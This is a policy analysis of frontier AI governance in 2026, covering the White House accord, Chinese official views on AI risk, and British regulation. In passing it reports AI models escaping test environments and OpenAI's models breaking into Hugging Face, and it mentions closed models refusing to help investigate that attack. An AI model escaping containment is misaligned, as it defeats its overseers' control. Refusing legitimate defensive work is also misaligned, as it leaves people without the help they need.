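By September, some technology company heads were suggesting that developers should slow frontier AI or risk losing control of it. The White House meeting at the end of that month followed these suggestions, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Supporting a slowdown in principle does not settle how much development should slow, who would enforce it, or whether it should start before China agrees to join.

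### The company heads who disagreed

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drew the opposite conclusion from that summer's events. On 24 July Huang argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI joined him in a letter supporting such models. Four days later Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a handful of companies and governments controlling AI.

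The danger that worried both men was the concentration of power. Someone with that as their main fear will see a licensing agency as part of the problem, because it would help decide who gets powerful AI. The weakness of their position is that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A Chinese company had just released one, Kimi K3, that performed close to the frontier. Huang's supporters could say that American restrictions would only leave the market to models like it. Amodei could reply that the release showed how quickly dangerous abilities spread.

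They also had commercial reasons for their views. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who builds or runs AI models, so it gains when more companies do so. Not everyone at Meta agreed with Zuckerberg. His chief scientist signed the pacing letter on the same day that Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". OpenAI backed both Huang's letter and the pacing letter. A company can consistently support open models now and a brake later, but the two would conflict if the brake had to cover open models.

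David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, objected to any new regulator. He told ministers at a G20 meeting in early September that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI. The United States planned to press other countries at the same meeting not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. But Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reports that the administration was still debating a body modelled on FINRA, so Hassabis's idea, or one very like it, had reached policymakers.

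### Whether the leading companies want to keep competitors out

Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted rules their smaller competitors couldn't afford. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process would require, while a start-up or an open-source project would have to find them. Amodei's proposed limits on distillation would also hurt companies that compete directly with Anthropic.

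Supporters usually reply that the proposals cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so most start-ups would never need a certificate. This is a good answer for a small firm that builds products on other companies' models, but it doesn't help a new company that wants to reach the frontier, or one that wants to release a frontier model openly.

The rules would apply to the leading companies first, which also counts against the charge. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and Amodei was still calling for mandatory testing six weeks later. His motives may be mixed, but officials can deal with that by looking closely at how the rules are designed. In Hassabis's plan, for example, the largest companies would presumably fund most of the regulator's budget, which could make it reluctant to offend them.

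Two other critics questioned the need for the letter. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the signatories worked at the companies concerned and "could just stop". The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signatories had already conceded that no company or country would slow down alone and had asked for international tools for that reason, but Catalini's question has no good answer until those tools exist.

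### How Trump responded

In mid-September, Trump publicly called concerns about AI safety a "HOAX", according to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which relied on reporting by The New York Times. Later that month he said he would leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought this put Trump at odds even with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and called the White House and its allies "lonely" in opposing government ground rules.

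Many of Trump's officials were less dismissive. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, describes senior officials meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. The split from the spring persisted. Bessent and Wiles encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worried that rules would slow development and reduce competition. In July, officials had privately admitted to Axios that leaving the companies entirely alone was untenable.

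It is hard to tell what Trump believed. He made the "hoax" remark about seven weeks before the midterm elections, when admitting a serious danger would have invited questions about what he was doing to prevent it. Yet his administration had restricted frontier models from two companies that summer because of their capabilities. He may have thought that hacking was a real risk and extinction was not, which would be consistent with his government's actions up to then.

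### The accord and the order of 29 September

On 29 September Trump brought technology executives to the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia. Both supporters and opponents of strict rules signed, which suggests that the accord required little of them.

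Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It would monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they did not hack into other systems.
- An internal team would check that this monitoring worked.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would check the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board would receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

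The accord's wording on hacking reflects the incidents of that summer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments. Most experts in the Council on Foreign Relations poll had expected a serious accident to bring change, but these incidents did not produce a binding rule, perhaps because they were not serious enough.

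None of the four layers would slow development or let the government stop a release. Under the accord, the auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. The signatories agreed only that turning the steps into law might make sense at some point. The document from that day with legal force was an executive order on terminology, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications.

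| Measure | Whom it covers | What they are supposed to do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing scheme under the June order | Developers of models with advanced hacking abilities | Give the government early access | Voluntary |
| Accord of 29 September | The six companies that signed | Set up the four layers of control | None |
| Order of 29 September | Federal agencies | Replace the term "artificial intelligence" | Binding on the agencies |

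Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised this preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

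Some officials think the accord could have more force than it appears to. Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal personnel office, argues that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. Presumably he means that a company could face lawsuits if it told investors its models were under control while its auditors reported otherwise. That would give boards a reason to take the audits seriously. But securities law protects investors who lose money because a company misled them, and most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt are not investors. A company could also avoid some of the legal risk by making vaguer promises.

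### The task force and the government's testers

Trump then gave the wider question to a new task force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it, with Vance and Bessent as members. Its members disagree about regulation, but Kupor, its co-chair, said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win. He said Trump's instructions were that nothing should hold up innovation and that America had to stay ahead while finding a safe path.

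The group has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due around the end of January 2027 if that period began in early October. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that one outcome may be to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. Kupor argued against fixed rules because knowledge about AI changes too quickly. That is a fair objection to a law that lists particular tests, but it is weaker if the law lets an agency update the tests, as Amodei's proposed regulator could.

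By then government testing had become more common in practice. The Commerce Department was running voluntary reviews, and sources told Axios it had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The department's testing centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) noted concerns about the centre's independence in its headline. If testers find a model dangerous, officials who want it released quickly could now hear first and press them to soften the finding. But the testers would also be closer to the people who make the decisions. The Mythos briefings had shifted policy in the spring because they reached Wiles and Bessent, and a report that stayed inside the Commerce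 Department might have achieved much less.

White House staffing also matters. When Wiles left, officials who wanted oversight lost one of their most powerful allies. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that she coordinated the government's AI policy for eight months and refers to a "void" after staff upheavals.

### The bills before Congress

The most detailed proposal in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. It would give the Commerce Department's testing centre $100 million a year and, like existing laws in California and New York, require frontier developers to publish safety information.

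The draft bill would also require outside audits. The testing centre would license the auditors, who would judge whether a company was doing enough about catastrophic risks and recommend changes if it wasn't. Under the September accord, an auditor only has to confirm that the company's own controls work as intended. The draft did not force companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

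In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. Supporters thought this was a reasonable concession to get federal oversight quickly. Several AI safety groups opposed the bill, partly because states would no longer be able to strengthen their own rules and Congress had passed nothing to replace them. Some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical as well. The bill could therefore stall even though many of its opponents wanted some kind of safety law.

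Other members wanted stricter measures. Representative Ted Lieu linked the pacing letter to a proposed "kill switch" bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The signatories of the pacing letter had singled out the same danger, but they asked for a way to manage it rather than a ban.

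Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. They can hold hearings and question company heads without Trump's cooperation, but they need his signature to pass a law unless two-thirds of each house votes to override him. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax can therefore still block a strict rule that most of Congress supports.

### Why agreement did not bring strict rules

The United States did not have mandatory testing by November, despite agreement on it among experts and company heads. This was partly because Congress rarely passes a major law within four months, particularly just before an election. The agreement was also limited, since company heads who all wanted testing disagreed on whether a regulator should be able to block a release.

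Access to the president may explain why Sacks, who can telephone Trump, got a policy close to the one he wanted, while more than 1,200 employees signed a letter without getting a law. But access also helped Bessent, Wiles, Amodei and Altman get a hearing, so it doesn't explain why Trump preferred Sacks's answer to theirs. Bessent and Wiles were at least as close to Trump as Sacks was, and they had spent months on the problem. Amodei sat at the table on 29 September, and Altman had discussed pacing tools with the White House.

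Another explanation is that US leaders believe AI is dangerous but give more weight to the race with China. This fits the instructions Kupor described and the measures the White House announced, since neither the June order nor the September accord lets the government delay a release against a company's wishes. It fits Trump less well, because he calls the danger a hoax. It also can't explain why the Commerce Department took two leading American models out of use in June. And a leader who feared both AI and China should have found the pacing letter attractive, because its signatories asked for tools that would let both countries slow down together. Trump did discuss AI with Xi that autumn, but he did not make those tools part of the September accord.

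The two explanations work better together. Belief in the race seems to have limited which general rules Trump would accept, while the people around him decided what happened within that limit. Bessent and Wiles did best when they could point to a specific model and a specific threat to banks. The company heads asked for a permanent system to deal with dangers that Trump did not publicly accept, which was easier for Sacks to argue against.

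The explanations are difficult to separate further because Sacks both has access to Trump and believes in the race with China. Trump's response to compulsory audits would be a useful test. Audits need not delay a release by much, so a president worried only about losing the lead should be willing to accept them. If the task force recommends them and Trump refuses, concern about China is probably not his main reason for opposing safety rules.

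## China's leaders on AI risk, and the talks with the United States

China's leaders talk about the risks of AI more readily than Donald Trump does, and AI services in China face stricter national rules than American services do. Yet in September 2026 Beijing dismissed an American call for a slowdown within two days. Many arguments about American policy depend on what China's leaders want. But *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), by the journalist Derek Thompson, reports that people in the AI industry often defend America's strategy after admitting that they are not experts on China.

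### Who shapes AI policy in China

Every Chinese institution that deals with AI answers to the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, Channing Lee (2026) sorts the institutions below that leadership into two loose camps.

The camp that cares most about control includes the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign espionage and domestic political security, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a Party body that regulates online content and assesses AI services. The other camp cares most about speed and includes the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Both agencies are central to "AI+", a national initiative to spread AI through the economy. Local officials also favour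 speed, because they want to build computing centres and show that their area uses AI.

Lee acknowledges that the camps overlap. For example, the industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI content. In November 2025 the CAC's own chief engineer, Wu Dong, said China would keep prioritising AI development until 2030 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*).

A smaller group of scientists worries about loss of control. One of them, Zeng Yi, runs an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, printed a conversation with him about superintelligence (Peng and Zeng, *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*, 2026). In July he told a forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, according to the news site Guancha (*The Risk of AI Replacing Humans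 and Causing Human Extinction Has Always Existed*, 2026). Other scientists have set up their own institute to work on frontier risks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expected it to face substantial challenges at home and growing tension abroad.

Lee judges that these scientists have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. The *People's Daily* would not have given Zeng space if the subject were forbidden, but that doesn't show that Xi listens to him. Reporters could work out who phoned Trump on the morning he cancelled a signing, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can do the same for Xi. Claims about who influences Xi therefore rest mostly on published speeches and on which ministry issues which rule.

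### One word for safety and security

Those texts are hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security and in the usual phrase for AI safety. The English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, written by a national standards committee called TC260, translates *anquan* as "security" when it calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", and as "safety" two principles later, when it calls for preventing "AI safety risks".

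A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may therefore mean that a model won't escape human control, that it won't help hackers, or that it won't spread criticism of the Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one, even when the English words are the same.

Context sometimes narrows the meaning of *anquan*. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, in a passage about public safety. An analyst told China Media Project that this was the first time such a high-level document had directly mentioned AI safety in that sense, rather than to mean content control.

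### Whether the Party's concern is control or safety

Lee argues that Americans are debating how fast frontier models should advance relative to people's ability to test and secure them, while in China the main tension is between speed and control. The Party wants people to use AI throughout the economy but fears losing its command over information, data and social order.

Lee's best evidence is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which came out on 13 September 2026 in a journal linked to the CAC. The finance site JRJ summarised it in *China's Minister of State Security: AI Brings Six Major Risks* (2026). Chen listed these dangers:

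1. Hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up division.
2. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos make cyberattacks cheaper and endanger critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by entering it into foreign products.
4. Some countries use their lead in AI, and export restrictions in the name of national security, to hold others back.
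5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions develop faster than the law, and make it hard to say who is responsible for harm.
6. AI gives the advantage in war to whoever can perceive, judge and strike most precisely.

Loss of control is not one of the six headings. Chen began with political security and, Lee reports, warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more technology made in China, none of which would slow development. Chen's earlier essay, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), called coordinating development and security a major principle of Party government.

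The list only partly supports Lee. Chen puts political security first, as a minister responsible for it naturally would. His second risk is the one that alarmed Scott Bessent in Washington, and Chen cited the same model. This is an ordinary fear of misuse and has little to do with censorship. His fourth risk is about rivalry with the United States. Chen seems to hold several of the beliefs that divide American officials into camps.

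Other official texts have taken loss of control more seriously, especially since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That month the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026). Zhong contrasted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control with Yann LeCun's doubts, and concluded that more and more people consider the risk real. He also used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips to explain that a system can do enormous harm without malice.

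Beijing had an obvious reason to publicise an American company's failure. Zhong blamed the incident on a US policy that gives too little weight to safety. He also criticised the European Union for rules that hold back innovation, and he opposed any refusal to develop AI. But he could have criticised American carelessness without telling readers that AI might escape human control.

According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* by jacquesthibs (2026), *Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others read it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. The journal did not call for a slowdown.

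The journal published more than one view of AI. On the same day, its website carried *In the Age of AI, Mental Powers Are More Precious*, an essay by the philosopher Zhou Guoping (2026). The essay argued that AI is a machine, not a new species, and shows no sign of consciousness or a moral will of its own. The two views can be consistent, since Bostrom's paperclip maker isn't conscious either, but a reader who considered only Zhou's argument would be less inclined to worry about AI.

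Xi's words fit both interpretations. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. He also compared AI to a legendary horse that should run "both fast and steady". The commentary *Let the Thousand-Li Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steady* (2026) explained that development stagnates without speed and becomes reckless without stability. Lee asks whose control Xi means by "human control".

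Lee's account still describes well which institutions have power. It is less accurate about what the Party now publishes, though Lee wrote before the November article and did say that loss of control appeared in Chinese policy. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so it has some reason to conclude that China's idea of safety is mostly about the Party.

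Chinese officials may fear losing control of AI less because they are confident in the state's power. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Those measures might work against a system running in one Chinese data centre, but they would not stop one that had copied itself to servers abroad.

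### Binding rules and voluntary frameworks

China's binding rules mostly answer the concerns of the internet regulator, while the documents about frontier risk are mostly voluntary.

| Measure | Force | What it asks of developers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules (in force 2022) | Binding | File details of certain algorithms with the CAC | Influence on public opinion, and treatment of users and workers |
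| Generative AI rules (2023) | Binding | Pass a security assessment before offering certain services to the public | Mainly political content |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Mark text, images, audio and video as AI-generated | Deepfakes, rumours and fraud |
| AI safety governance framework | Voluntary | Follow guidance on many risks, including loss of control and biological misuse in the latest version | Both content and frontier risk |
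| Seoul commitments (2024) and a later Chinese industry pledge | Voluntary | Manage the risks of frontier models | Frontier risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Voluntary | Watch for "yellow lines" and "red lines" in a model's abilities | Frontier risk |

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that control of information was central to the early binding rules, but the algorithm rules also restrict price discrimination and protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Filing also gives officials a way to learn how companies train their systems, which a future government could use for other purposes.

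The rules mainly cover services for the public. A Chinese company could therefore test an unreleased model without prior approval, and that model could break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did. The frameworks that cover such dangers are voluntary. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. Lee adds that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking a rule on political content, which could ruin their business, than about future dangerous abilities.

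This may be starting to change. In *Riding the Thousand-Li Horse of AI Well*, a *People's Daily* article prompted by the OpenAI incident, Meng Fanzhe (2026) says the authorities have ordered a mandatory national standard on basic security for AI agents. The standard would turn part of the concern about loss of control into a binding rule if it limited what agents can do without permission, but not if it dealt only with passwords and leaked data.

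Zhang Hongshi (2026) asked for more in a December article in the same newspaper, *Speeding Up a Safe and Controllable AI Development System*. He wants officials to monitor high-risk systems closely, keep audit records and make sure a person can take over. He also wants safety requirements to apply from a model's development to its retirement. But Zhang heads a provincial academy of social sciences and doesn't make national rules.

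### Whether China is racing for AGI

The Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI. Under "AI+", it wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, which doesn't require building a system smarter than people. Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern* (2025) describes six areas of action, including science, industry and public welfare, and eight kinds of support.

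The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 has a similar emphasis. *What We Need More as AI Gets Stronger* (2026), an article by Yang Jianlei in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, quotes the plan's call to expand "AI+" and use China's data, complete industrial system and many places to apply AI. Yang describes AI as a tool of production and rejects the idea of a separate digital mind. He thinks competition is shifting from the size of models to their use in real industries, where China is strong.

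These texts support the view that China isn't racing to build AGI, because a government that expected one system to decide the contest would presumably put that system at the centre of its plans.

But Yang also wants China to move from following other countries to leading them, and he refers to "extraordinary measures" in support of national plans. He admits that China still depends on others for its best training chips. That makes the plans hard to interpret, because a country that wanted AGI but lacked chips would also talk about factories and efficiency. If chips became easier to get and Beijing steered most of them into large training runs rather than industry, the case that China is racing to build AGI would be stronger.

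Chinese companies speak much more like their American rivals than China's leaders do. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu's goal is close to what more than a thousand American employees asked governments to prepare for. Some of this is marketing, and a company can say it wants self-improving AI long before it can build it.

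Competition also affects people who would rather not take part. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, expects AI to match his specialist work within a year. In a blog post translated by Zhang in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he wrote that other companies would build the models anyway if he slowed down, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." The worried government in the two-government example reasons the same way. But Liu's rivals include other Chinese companies, and Beijing could in principle slow all the Chinese companies down at once.

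Spending figures don't settle whether China is racing to build AGI. Private investment in Chinese AI in 2024 was less than a tenth of the American figure, which suggests that it is not, but this leaves out state money and much of what large companies spend from their own profits. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud computing and AI over three years. A large budget also doesn't show whether the money is for AGI or for ordinary services.

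American security analysts tend to think China is racing to build AGI. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and argues that the Party treats those systems as tools for political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. That may well be true, but a government can use AI against its rivals without believing that the first country to reach AGI will dominate permanently.

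The Chinese government seems to be racing to spread AI while several companies try to build AGI, and it has shown little wish to stop them. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they would have less reason to risk everything on being first, because they wouldn't expect the winner to gain permanent control. They would also have less reason to accept a pause, because they wouldn't expect the catastrophe it would prevent.

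### Beijing's reply to the slowdown call

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the "worldwide pacing of the frontier". He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, and said that global pacing would need China's cooperation. He also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

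Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all sides should work together on AI, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Lee reports that Chinese state media called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

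Guo was answering a question about the whole essay, so his reply is poor evidence that China would reject every agreement to slow down. Amodei had asked China to slow down with the United States while also asking the United States to keep China behind. An American president would probably refuse a Chinese proposal on equivalent terms. Amodei could answer that he has to persuade Washington too, and that officials there would never accept a pause that let China catch up. But reassuring them by calling for China to be kept behind gives Chinese officials a reason to refuse.

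Distrust of closed American AI companies made this worse. The day after Amodei's essay, Liu wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that everyone should have cheap and open access to it. Meng used the Hugging Face incident to make a similar case. The company's engineers had to investigate the attack with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because safeguards stopped several closed models from helping. To people with this view, a slowdown led by closed American companies looks like their attempt to keep powerful AI for themselves.

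The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies because it sees AI as a matter of sovereignty. But the article also reports that China had quietly updated its own framework on AI risks. China was evidently willing to write about loss of control, even though it would not let Anthropic set the terms.

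Kyle Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, thinks AI safety will have to become a domestic priority for Chinese policymakers rather than a foreign demand. He cites climate change as a precedent, arguing that after a turning point in the late 2000s, China's leaders came to believe climate change was real and serious, and then acted for their own reasons. The comparison is encouraging, but clean energy also gave China new export industries and made it less dependent on imported oil. A slowdown in frontier AI offers no such benefits, so leaders would have to be motivated more by their belief in the danger.

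### What Trump and Xi wrote down, and what they only said

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a report from CISS at Tsinghua University. They met again in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

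| Meeting | In writing | Only said aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A White House fact sheet announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents | Xi said AI must stay under human control. Trump said he still intended to outpace China |
| Shenzhen, November | China's short record of the meeting | Trump said the two would do "some joint guardrails". Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI |

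The September results were modest. The dialogue had been on the agenda since May, so the incident channel was the more concrete addition. If an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was not deliberate, which might prevent a dangerous mistake. But the channel works only if a government will admit an accident, and it gives neither side a way to check what the other is building. The fact sheet was also an American document, not a text that both leaders signed.

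Neither leader agreed to slow AI down. Before the talks, Trump wrote that China, like him, wanted to leave AI as it was. China did not want a slowdown, but Trump's statement left out Xi's requests. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) summarized the meeting as Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs. According to the White House, the two agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

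At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump spoke of joint guardrails. He may have been willing to accept a deal with China but not worldwide rules. He gave no details, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports only that, according to China, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control".

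The agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions sounds more specific, but the evidence for it is weaker. Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Human involvement could mean an officer approving a computer's list of targets in a few seconds or spending an hour checking it.

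In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of their meeting. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but because it exists only in his recollection, officials in either country would find it harder to hold the other to it. It also limits how armies use AI, not how companies build it, so even a detailed written version would not change the pace of frontier development.

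## Britain, the European Union and California compared

Leaders in Britain, the European Union and California have all warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they have adopted different rules. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to test them, California requires developers to publish how they manage the risks, and Britain still relies on companies to cooperate. All three governments worry about falling behind economically, so that worry alone can't explain the differences.

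### Sunak's warnings and the Bletchley summit

In a speech on 26 October 2023, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme case people could lose control of it completely. He did not want AI companies "marking their own homework". But he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

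Sunak instead set up a state testing body, the AI Safety Institute, to give the government its own experts. A week after the speech, he hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Neither the declaration nor the testing agreement was legally binding, and Politico reported in April 2024 that several of the companies had yet to give the institute access to models before release.

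Sunak had a good reason to wait before legislating, but that reason weakens as the testers learn more. By October 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026), but Britain still had no law on frontier AI.

### How Britain's promised law slipped

Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim in vaguer words and did not name a bill.

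In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement at the Paris AI summit calling for AI to be inclusive and sustainable. Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. At the summit, the US vice president, JD Vance, warned Europeans that too much regulation could kill the industry.

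Britain's refusal to sign the statement is weak evidence on its own that it followed Trump away from safety. The statement contained little about catastrophic risk, so a government that feared losing control of AI could also have found it inadequate. Other decisions from that month are stronger evidence. Ministers renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias. The Guardian reported that they had also delayed the AI bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, this time because ministers wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

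Ministers under Prime Minister Andy Burnham talk quite openly about losing control of AI. Narayan told Parliament that the government must prepare for AI agents that act beyond their instructions and "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

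He evidently didn't think a frontier AI law was necessary yet. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he had recently told an audience at the Labour conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

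John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the minister overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but has probably not committed a crime. Even if the minister were right about copyright, the minister's argument would miss the main danger, because a British ban on building superintelligence would not protect British people from one that a company built in California.

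In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also asked him to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The letter was published by ControlAI, whose briefings had already persuaded many parliamentarians to sign its own statement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

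A committee of MPs took a more conventional line in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The institute can't require companies to show it a model before release or tell it about an accident, and companies don't have to act if it thinks their model is unsafe. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment.

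### Britain's fear of losing access

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law in a BBC interview. He feared that Britain might pass one and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, and said that no single country could pass such a law. In the same interview, he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks go away (Corbett 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

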